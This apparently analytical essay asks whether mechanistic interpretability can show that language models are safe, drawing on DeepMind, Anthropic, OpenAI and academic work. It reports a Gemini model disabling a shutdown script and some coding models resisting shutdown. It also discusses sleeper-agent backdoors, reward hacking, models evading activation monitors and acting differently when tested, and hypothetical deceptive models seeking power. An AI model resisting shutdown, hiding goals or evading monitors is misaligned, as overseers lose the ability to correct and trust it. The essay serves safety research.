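In 2025, results like these changed the plans of one of the largest interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind. In March, its researchers announced that they would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In December, they said complete reverse engineering was no longer their main goal.

The team regretted how it had measured progress. For much of 2024, it had tried to reduce the sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error for a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great achievement, but nobody could say how useful a slightly smaller error was. The team learned more from a few tasks with clear outcomes, such as detecting harmful requests.

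The team now advises researchers to start with a goal that matters for safety and then choose a proxy task, one they can carry out on today's models and whose success would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal. A poorly chosen task can mislead them. For example, a lie detector that only flags cases where a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on many tests but miss any deception that the model did not state outright. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how the task might differ from the goal.

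Its other main rule is to try the simplest method first. The team followed this rule when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and the researchers had told it that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

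The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused. It could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model complied every time. They had planned to use more complicated methods if necessary, but never had to look inside the network.

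Written reasoning may not always be so informative, since a model can leave out what influenced it. The clarification may not work on every model either. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after receiving it, and the DeepMind team could not investigate because those models are closed. But starting with an SAE of Gemini would have taken far more effort and, at best, led to the same answer.

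The team gave several reasons for abandoning complete reverse engineering. It still seemed a long way off, partly because larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their errors. The field's practical successes had come from very incomplete explanations. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Nearly all progress had been on the clear structure. They also think very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, which favours methods that could be ready in time.

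They want others to keep pursuing complete reverse engineering as one approach among several, and say they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked.

### What short-term tests might miss

A new theory often performs worse than established methods for years before it overtakes them. If researchers drop every idea that fails to beat a baseline within a few weeks, they may drop the ideas that would have explained the most. They may also drift towards questions on which progress is easy to score.

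In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked how interpretability would ever reduce risk. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that year that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because people can rarely imagine the uses of a breakthrough before it happens. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, he argued, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo saw interpretability as the best hope for a principled understanding of how neural networks work, and thought that was reason enough to pursue it.

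When Segerie later reviewed his own post, he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional ones at a practical goal on a realistic task, though he was no longer confident that this would remain true. He also conceded that he had been too dismissive of scientific understanding. One study that impressed him extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any person, and taught them to expert players. But he suspected that future AI systems would be able to teach people such concepts directly.

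The history of electricity shows that research with no apparent use can become valuable, but it doesn't help us predict which research will. People remember Galileo because his curiosity led somewhere, and they forget the many researchers whose curiosity didn't. Ngo's argument therefore supports doing some research without a practical goal. Apart from his claim that interpretability is the best route to understanding neural networks, the argument is less useful for deciding how much of that research should be interpretability.

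The DeepMind team accepts part of the objection, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. It recommends that researchers who follow their curiosity stop every couple of weeks to ask whether they have found anything, which is a milder demand than beating a baseline. A proxy task can also test understanding. Anthropic's researchers predicted from a mechanism in Haiku that inserting @@ into a passage about aluminium would disrupt the model's line breaks, and it did. The result had no practical use, but it counts as a success by the DeepMind team's standard because the prediction was risky and came true.

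Interpretability research also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of what the same people could have done instead. Barez and colleagues include this among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A field can be valuable and still have too many people in it. Suppose a breakthrough would be worth 1,000 units of risk reduction, and that 10 researchers would have a 10% chance of achieving it and 100 researchers a 20% chance. The extra 90 researchers would add 100 units in expectation, so the field would have too many people if those 90 could reduce risk by more than that elsewhere.

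| Researchers | Added chance of a breakthrough | Expected value added | Value per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 10 points | 100 | 10 |
| Next 90 | 10 points | 100 | 1.1 |

If each researcher could produce 3 units by designing behavioural tests instead, only the first ten of the hundred should study interpretability. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that Ngo and Segerie disagree less than they seem to. Segerie believed that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability, and that work on evaluations and companies' safety policies had reduced risk more than interpretability had. Ngo agreed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, even though he thought it the most promising way to understand deep learning.

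Pressure for practical results is growing within the field. Barez and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues (2026) among recent calls for higher standards and for findings that people can use in evaluating models and in other applications. This is reasonable to ask of a paper that presents its method as a tool, and it would have exposed the weak baselines behind some early claims for SAEs. But not every paper should have to meet this standard. The work that first described induction heads did not produce a better model, but other researchers later used the discovery to build one.

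## Can interpretability show that a model is safe?

Finding a danger in a model is much easier than showing that it contains none. Three teams found the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game, and their finding was valid regardless of how much of the model they had left unexamined. If they had found nothing, the model might have been harmless, or they might have looked in the wrong places.

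Behavioural evaluation has the same problem, since a tester can try a million prompts and miss the one that makes the model behave dangerously. Interpretability seems to avoid this problem because a model has a fixed number of weights, which researchers could in principle examine in full, whereas the possible prompts are endless. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. At present, developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts until one works. If they could look inside models, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

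A tool that detects most problems would be valuable even if it missed some, but a developer who wants to rule out every jailbreak has to know that she has missed nothing.

### Listing every feature

One plan for ruling out dangers is enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous capabilities or intentions. In an informal note on the field's future, Chris Olah described a version in which researchers would first solve the problem of superposition. They could then make claims about all of a model's circuits, for example that none carries out deliberate deception.

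In his 2023 critique, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called enumerative safety "doomed from the start". His main objection was that a feature is not dangerous or safe by itself. A feature for guns might mean that the model is planning violence, or only that it can recognise a gun. He compared features to atoms, which are a poor guide to whether the substance they form is dangerous. Chlorine is poisonous, for example, but table salt contains it. In Claude Mythos Preview, the features for security risks turned out to restrain the model, which supports his objection.

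Segerie also argued that the properties people worry about belong to the whole model. One is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. This probably draws on features for the date, the place and what users need. Each feature is harmless, and removing them would make the assistant worse. Even if no single part of a system were dangerous, the system could deceive people because of how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings.

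Another of his objections has held up less well. In 2023, researchers had no convincing way to deal with superposition, so they would have had to check every direction in activation space, which is infeasible. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since given them lists of features they can read, which is one of the main reasons he has become more hopeful. But two SAEs trained on the same activations can have mostly different features, so researchers who check every feature on one list still haven't checked the whole model.

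*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, accepts that researchers are unlikely to understand a model down to every neuron, but argues that safety does not require it. An engineer can examine a bridge's beams and rods to work out whether it will stand, without knowing how the crystals in the steel are arranged. Neural networks may have a similar separation of scales, with induction heads at a low level and, for example, a record of the position in a chess game at a higher one. Deception would be a high-level behaviour. If only a few such behaviours are active at each token, software could check them all with little computation while the model writes.

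This makes the task easier, because researchers only have to show that no deceptive mechanism is running at the moment, not that the model contains none. But they would have to recognise every relevant high-level behaviour and be confident that nothing important at a lower level escapes the check. The reply offers this as a "plausible myth" and does not claim that it is more likely than not. This answers the claim that interpretability could never work, but developers can't yet rely on it.

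### What a sample of features can show

Suppose that checking features one by one did make sense. In 2024, Anthropic trained an SAE with about 34 million features on one of its models, far more than a team could read. A researcher draws 1,000 of these features at random and finds nothing dangerous. If a fraction p of all the features is dangerous, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. To find the largest p that is still compatible with it at the usual 95% level, she solves

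(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. In a dictionary of 34 million, that is about 100,000 features.

So her sample is good evidence that fewer than one feature in a hundred is dangerous, but it can't rule out 100,000 dangerous features, because finding rarer features requires a larger sample.

| Dangerous features in the dictionary | Features to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
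|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 102,000 |
| 100 | 1 million |
| 10 | 8.8 million |
| 1 | 32.3 million |

Reading the features in the last row at one minute each would take one person about 270 years of full-time work. Researchers can have a language model read them instead, but it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless feature in 1,000, people will have 34,000 false alarms to review. If it also has a 10% chance of missing any particular dangerous feature, that risk remains even when it reads the whole dictionary.

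Researchers usually search for suspicious features instead of drawing them at random. This is a better way to find a danger, but a search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper limit on how common dangerous features are, because features outside the search could not be selected. Barez and colleagues describe an imaginary safety team that studies the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. A feature that the team skipped because its label seemed innocent could still contribute to deception.

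Harm may also come from a combination of harmless features, as in the example of situational awareness. A dictionary of 34 million features contains about 580 trillion pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would finish in about a week, but checking every group of three at the same rate would take about 200,000 years. Researchers could skip most of these groups because their features never occur together. They would still need a way to recognise dangerous combinations, which they lack even for single features.

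The dictionary may also leave out the dangerous computation. Anthropic's features for Claude 3.5 Haiku did not show what made it refuse the request with scrambled spelling, and a mechanism for deception could be missing in the same way. Barez and colleagues therefore say that a researcher who finds no such mechanism in a replacement model can claim only that she did not find it there, which they consider far from a useful guarantee.

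### Auditing a model for deception

A less ambitious plan is to look only for deception. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once suggested that researchers might be able to detect it by examining random parts of a model and identifying the circuits there. Segerie did not see how this would help, since researchers had worked out how GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence received something and had learned nothing about deception from it. He also cited the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, on which only the top two offer any way to deal with deception. Segerie thought the field had reached the second level from the bottom.

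Hubinger, whom Segerie quotes, worried that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle, but it would still do something if it were put in one. Similarly, a model might behave well because obeying whoever is in charge is usually a good way to gain influence. It could do this without yet having a plan to seize power, so an auditor who read its activations during a test would not find one.

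The robot's behaviour in a jungle still depends on its program, so this argument does not show that the danger is undetectable in principle. An auditor could study how the weights would make the model behave in other situations, or put the model in such a situation and read its activations. But the auditor would have to predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which researchers have so far managed only for narrow behaviours.

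Segerie thought other ways of studying deception deserved more attention, such as checking whether a model's answers are consistent, reading its written reasoning, or building small models that deceive people in known ways. He expected that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have done so through ordinary prompting.

Results since then suggest that he was too pessimistic about what activations can reveal. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to behave well until they encounter a trigger. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's activations could reveal this hidden behaviour, which standard behavioural tests had missed. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. Neither this version nor the ordinary one showed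 misaligned behaviour on their main test, but an SAE feature for a "toxic persona" was more active in the version that had learned to cheat.

In both cases, the researchers knew they had trained the model to do something wrong. A model that became deceptive by accident might not have the same signature. Training can also teach a model to avoid triggering a monitor that reads its activations, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model has had a chance to adapt to the monitor.

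An audit also has to find more than people could find with simpler tools. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, models that describe activations in words, have not clearly improved the results of automated auditing agents. Segerie's case against auditing by interpretability alone therefore remains fairly strong, even though activations can reveal problems that outputs do not.

### Proofs about very small networks

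A mathematical proof would avoid the problem of sampling. For the small network in the first section, a few lines of algebra showed that the output never exceeds 1 for any input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove guarantees about the performance of small transformers, using an explanation of how the models work to keep the proofs short.

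"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small networks that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each network has one attention layer with a single head, and no MLP. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and count the right answers. This proves how accurate the network is, but the method soon becomes impossible for larger problems. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion inputs.

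The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. The network then copies whatever the head attends to. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

From this explanation they derived guarantees of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

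The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, the order of the numbers has a tiny effect on the attention head, so the proof assumes the numbers always come in the most harmful order.

One of Gross and colleagues' shortcuts uses simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. They proved that if a network gives the right answer for certain simple sequences made from the numbers in an input, it must also give the right answer for that input, so a computer only has to check the simple sequences. Other shortcuts use more of the explanation and need less computation. The table gives averages for 151 trained networks, whose true accuracy was 99.92%.

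| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up uncertain quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut reduced the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduced the work by a further factor of 16 but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and a few of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

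These proofs can also test explanations. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. Researchers have to turn the explanation into a program that calculates a number, so they can't make a vague one pass by describing it well.

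The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is the build-up of small errors. In an invented example, a network's right answer leads the next best by 5 points, and ten components each add an unexplained error of 0.6 points, either for or against the right answer. A proof has to allow for all ten errors counting against the right answer, for a total of 6 points, so it can't guarantee that the network is right. But if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, all ten count against the right answer only once in 1,024 cases. With nine against and one in favour, the total is only 4.8 points, so the network is right 99.9% of the time.

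Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. When they simplified each of several grids of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up. (The limits that Ladner and Althoff proved on the errors of replacement models also grew in later layers.)

Other researchers have since used compact proofs on the card-shuffling network, but that network is also small. Gross and colleagues left MLPs, which every ordinary language model has, to future work.

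Even if the method worked on a language model, a guarantee of average accuracy would not show that the model was safe. A bound of 95.3% leaves room for errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a hidden trigger may be just one of them. The method can in principle prove other properties, but someone has to define them mathematically. This is easy for "outputs the largest number", but nobody knows how to do it for "does not deceive the user".

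Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. In the invented example, assuming that the ten errors are independent would raise the figure from zero to 99.9%. That assumption is sensible for ordinary errors, but much less safe if someone may have hidden a mechanism in the network, because the mechanism's parts would be working together.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

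In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a model from any practical inspection. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a model that decides on loans. The contractor plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets him get any application approved by changing a few of its details. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank could not find a single application on which this model and an honest one differ, unless it had the key or an impossible amount of computing time.

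That result concerns testing the model from outside, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data can't tell in any reasonable time whether the network has a backdoor. So no interpretability method can be both fast and certain to find every possible backdoor.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts this conclusion and expects it to hold for future designs too. But it points out that a network that *could* contain an undetectable mechanism may not have one. Ordinary training gradually adjusts weights to fit data, and the methods networks learn this way are a special class that is probably easier to understand. Similarly, no procedure can settle every question about every possible program, but engineers have proved important properties of real ones, including parts of operating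 systems.

This is a good reply for a company that examines a model it has trained itself, because training is very unlikely to produce something as intricate as a cryptographic code by chance. It is less useful to a bank or regulator that receives a finished model from someone it does not trust, because that person may have built the backdoor on purpose. The bank or regulator would do better to supervise the training. In the stronger of Goldwasser's results, for example, the contractor follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so the bank could insist on choosing those numbers itself.

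A mechanism can also be hard to find without being impossible to find. A learned mechanism that has nothing to do with cryptography could still be too spread out or too strange for present methods. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely her tools are to find an ordinary problem.

### One layer of defence

Nanda once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer models, but he no longer expects interpretability to give a firm guarantee of safety. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025, he said that no field of safety research should be expected to provide one. He still thought that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", and that developers should combine interpretability with other methods. This is often called the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but the other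 slices in a stack can cover them. Wiblin then suggested that interpretability could not be enough by itself because, even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

How much protection an imperfect method adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as other safeguards. Suppose developers produce 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. An interpretability audit would catch 60 of the 100 before release, and a separate safeguard, such as an output filter, would prevent harm from 70 of the 100.

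| Defences | Dangerous models that cause harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Audit only | 40 |
| Safeguard only | 30 |
| Both, if they fail independently | 12 |
| Both, if the safeguard fails only for models that the audit also misses | 30 |

In the best case for Nanda's argument, the 60 models that the audit catches include all 30 that the safeguard misses, so no model causes harm. In the last row of the table, the audit catches none of those 30 and adds nothing. An audit that is less accurate than the safeguard can therefore still be useful if it tends to catch models that the safeguard misses. Interpretability may do this, because a model that writes nothing suspicious may still have activations that reveal a problem. But if researchers find all their suspicious features by looking at what the model writes, the audit and the safeguard are likely to miss the same problems.

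Barez and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Nanda. In their survey, they call mechanistic interpretability "one component of a defence-in-depth safety strategy" and say that it can't guarantee safety by itself. Except for high-stakes uses, they would generally let developers deploy models that meet well-defined practical standards without a complete explanation of how they work. Critics such as Segerie could accept most of this. The remaining dispute is over how many researchers should work on mechanistic interpretability.

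Anthropic has used interpretability to assess its own models in limited ways that did not require showing that a dangerous mechanism was absent. For Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to help explain hacking attempts that the model had already made. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that the model behaved worse when they suppressed its awareness of being tested, which gave a reason to trust good test results less.

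The same evidence could support part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long asked for such arguments. A safety case for a language model might include the premise that the model's good behaviour in tests was not merely due to recognising them as tests. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is direct evidence about this premise, and researchers could carry it out without listing the model's features or understanding the whole network. Other premises, such as that the company can stop the model quickly if something goes wrong, do not involve interpretability.

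### The cost of false confidence

Even a useful audit can do harm if people trust it too much. In the table above, 30 dangerous models cause harm when the safeguard is used alone. If a developer adds the audit and feels reassured enough to drop the safeguard, the number rises to 40, even though the audit worked as it should. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability.

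Segerie thought that interpretability made this mistake especially easy. He recalled spending five hours on the mechanism of induction heads and feeling that he understood much more, but he later thought this feeling was mostly an illusion. He also suspected that some safety research at large companies serves to make their other work look legitimate, though he offered little evidence for this. Sincere researchers can also mistake a clear diagram of one circuit for knowledge of the whole model.

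Attempts to edit a model's factual knowledge show how this can happen. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda discussed a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the edited model described how to get to Rome, as if the fact had changed. But later work suggested that the edit had drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. The model also answered "Rome" when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

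Whether a method removes knowledge or only suppresses it matters if the knowledge is dangerous. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that knows nothing about biological weapons. If its method only suppresses the knowledge, Nanda warned, anyone with the weights can bring it back fairly easily. This could happen even if the company's tests showed that the model couldn't answer questions about such weapons and its researchers had a plausible account of where the knowledge used to be.

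Newer methods try to remove the knowledge itself. One, PISCES, uses an SAE to find the features for a concept and then edits the weights that produce them. Barez and colleagues report that it reduces the model's accuracy on the unwanted subject almost to chance and does less damage elsewhere than earlier methods. They also warn that some prompts may still elicit the remaining knowledge, and that nothing would alert the developer if they did. Similarly, a team could correctly identify and remove a circuit for deception, and a backup pathway could then take over.

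These failures are hard to notice because the tools give no error message when a steering direction stops working on a new kind of text or a feature stops activating for its concept. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring how well their tools work after release, and test them against attackers who know exactly how the tools operate.

For some dangers, developers may get better evidence of safety by keeping the relevant knowledge out of the model. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered material about biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning this material when the researchers later trained them on 300 million tokens of it. This is not proof either, and a model that can search the web may find the missing information there. But because the researchers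 controlled the training data, they did not have to search the finished network for traces of the knowledge.

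## Can a large network be fully understood at all?

To rule out a hidden danger by inspection, a developer would have to understand the whole network, or at least be sure that nothing important lay outside the part she understood. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not work out. Their reasoning has four steps:

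1. Large networks are complex systems, in which countless weak connections between a huge number of parts produce behaviour that a few of those parts alone would not.
2. People can only use an explanation that is short enough to hold in mind, so an explanation of a network with terabytes of weights has to leave almost everything out.
3. What it leaves out will include edge cases, the unusual situations that no simple rule covers, and these are often where the risks are.
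4. Researchers should therefore start from high-level patterns, as meteorologists and psychologists do, instead of from neurons and circuits.

They support this with a list of disappointments, including Google DeepMind's decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed between datasets.

### Weather and parking spaces

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule of air. But meteorologists do use more detail than large patterns such as storms. Their forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and apply the laws of physics to each one. The programs can ignore individual molecules because a few averages, such as temperature and pressure, contain nearly all the information needed about a box.

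The comparison with weather can't show whether networks have a similar middle level, though induction heads suggest that they sometimes do. Relying on averages may also be riskier in a network than in the atmosphere. No molecule of air is special, but someone who plants a backdoor might change only a small part of a network, and an average could hide the change.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to people, who often can't explain their own decisions. A driver may not know why she chose one parking space over the next, because too many small factors contributed. Researchers can't return her brain to its earlier state and repeat the choice with a nearby tree removed, but they can record every activation in a network, switch off any unit and rerun the same input as often as they like. They might still find that a thousand small factors produced the output, in which case an accurate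 explanation would be long.

### How short can an explanation be?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that a paragraph of text could capture a large model's behaviour. A paragraph is roughly a kilobyte, and a terabyte-sized model contains a billion times as much data. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they add, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contained a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

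This is a good argument against summarising a whole model in a paragraph, but most questions don't need such a summary. For example, "Dallas features activated Texas features" is a short and useful part of the reason why Haiku answered "Austin", although it leaves out nearly everything else Haiku can do. An explanation also doesn't have to be small enough for one person to remember all of it. Engineers maintain operating systems with millions of lines of code by looking up the parts they need.

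The argument is stronger for questions about every possible input. The answer to "Will this model ever help someone make a nerve agent?" may be just "no", but justifying it could mean dealing with every edge case separately. Gross and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their tiny networks, where shorter proofs guaranteed much less.

If an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do for 99.9% of requests, and the model receives 100 million requests a day, the explanation will be wrong 100,000 times a day. Most of these errors would be harmless if they were randomly distributed, but Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that the explanation would fail more often on dangerous requests, because these tend to be unusual. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that people looking for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

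A good method can reduce this risk by marking the cases it does not cover, as the error terms did in Anthropic's graph of the request with scrambled spelling. A developer could then study those cases more closely, but would still miss any edge case that the method explained wrongly and did not mark.

### Representation engineering

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering (RepE), which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers who use it take patterns of activity across many neurons as their basic units, and don't try to work out how particular neurons or circuits produce them. In a typical case, they record a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements and find the direction that best separates the two. They can then measure how far new activations lie along this direction, or add it to the activations to steer the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott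 report that RepE has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, edited their values, and made them unlearn concepts with dangerous uses.

As evidence for working at this level, they note that models often keep the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. That may be right, but a later layer can also compensate for a missing one, as *The Hydra Effect* describes, and someone who looked only at the overall behaviour would miss this.

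The compression argument also applies to RepE. A direction for honesty reduces a complicated property to one number, so it probably leaves out at least as many edge cases as a circuit does. Aghzal and colleagues used much the same technique to steer their web-browsing agent, and the steering corrected fewer errors when only the format of a list changed. RepE also has to beat simpler methods, and in AxBench, steering with a difference in means did far worse than prompting.

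Unlearning is a particularly hard test, because a model can behave as if it had lost information that it still contains. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They partly worked out how the methods hid it by studying individual neurons, the level of detail that Hendrycks and Hiscott consider unpromising. Their result is about unlearning methods in general, but any claim to have removed knowledge with RepE should have to pass the same test.

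The main advantage of representation engineering (RepE) is that its users can judge it by whether the model behaves better, without claiming a complete explanation. For example, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested without explaining how the model recognises a test. But a researcher who claims to have explained only one circuit isn't claiming a complete explanation either. If compression makes complete understanding impossible, it does so whether researchers start from neurons or from high-level patterns.

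Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, also did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside them. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, he said in October 2024 that the reasons were fundamental, though people could find interesting clues. He proposed a different remedy, hoping that developers could make the process by which an AI reaches its answers divisible into parts that people can interpret.

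### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also train networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it easier to see what the neuron does.

Gao and colleagues want to understand a model's computations fully, down to individual weights. Their case starts from a weakness of sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. These methods produce readable circuits by skipping over calculations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the researchers' choice of what to skip as well as the model's real mechanism.

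The researchers trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the number of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

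For each task, the researchers used an automatic procedure to look for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 while the rest of the network was held at its average activation. In the usual units, that loss means typically giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

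The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so even here most of their connections do something else.

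A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a fixed value, averages this over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another:

average = number of opening brackets / number of tokens.

The real circuit uses other numbers, but suppose that it counts any average above 0.15 as a nested list.

| Tokens so far | Opening brackets | Average | Circuit's answer |
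|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| 40 | 2 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would fool the model. Long lists did fool it, even when the researchers used the whole network instead of just the circuit. More surprisingly, the lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is a good answer to the charge that detailed explanations miss edge cases, because the researchers found this one by studying the mechanism.

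Sparse models also weaken the claim that a network with a short explanation would be more efficient. They are easier to explain, but Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers have had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

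The evidence is also narrow in some of the ways critics complain about. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and each task took about a day. Some parts of these circuits had a clear meaning on the task but not across the full range of training text.

Later work has extended the approach to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) presents evidence that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in the dense comparison models. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may cover only part of its role.

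To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Their results are preliminary. Because the sparse model is a replacement model, researchers would again have to check that it computes its answers the same way as the original.

### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks ordinary networks are already readable. On 15 October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that networks overlap features because they have too few neurons.

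A small example shows why superposition would make neurons so hard to read. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to keep track of three concepts. It can give each concept its own mixture of activations:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1 | 0 |
| Songs | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for songs, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the number in the "songs" row and adds the results. If the text is only about songs, the total is about 1. The same calculation with the "cars" or "taxes" row gives about −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The method gets less reliable when concepts occur together, because a text about both cars and songs scores only about 0.5 for each.

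The network would work just as well if the rows for cars and taxes were swapped. Under superposition, concepts that share a neuron may therefore have nothing in common, and researchers have to separate them before they can study anything else. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an attempt to do this.

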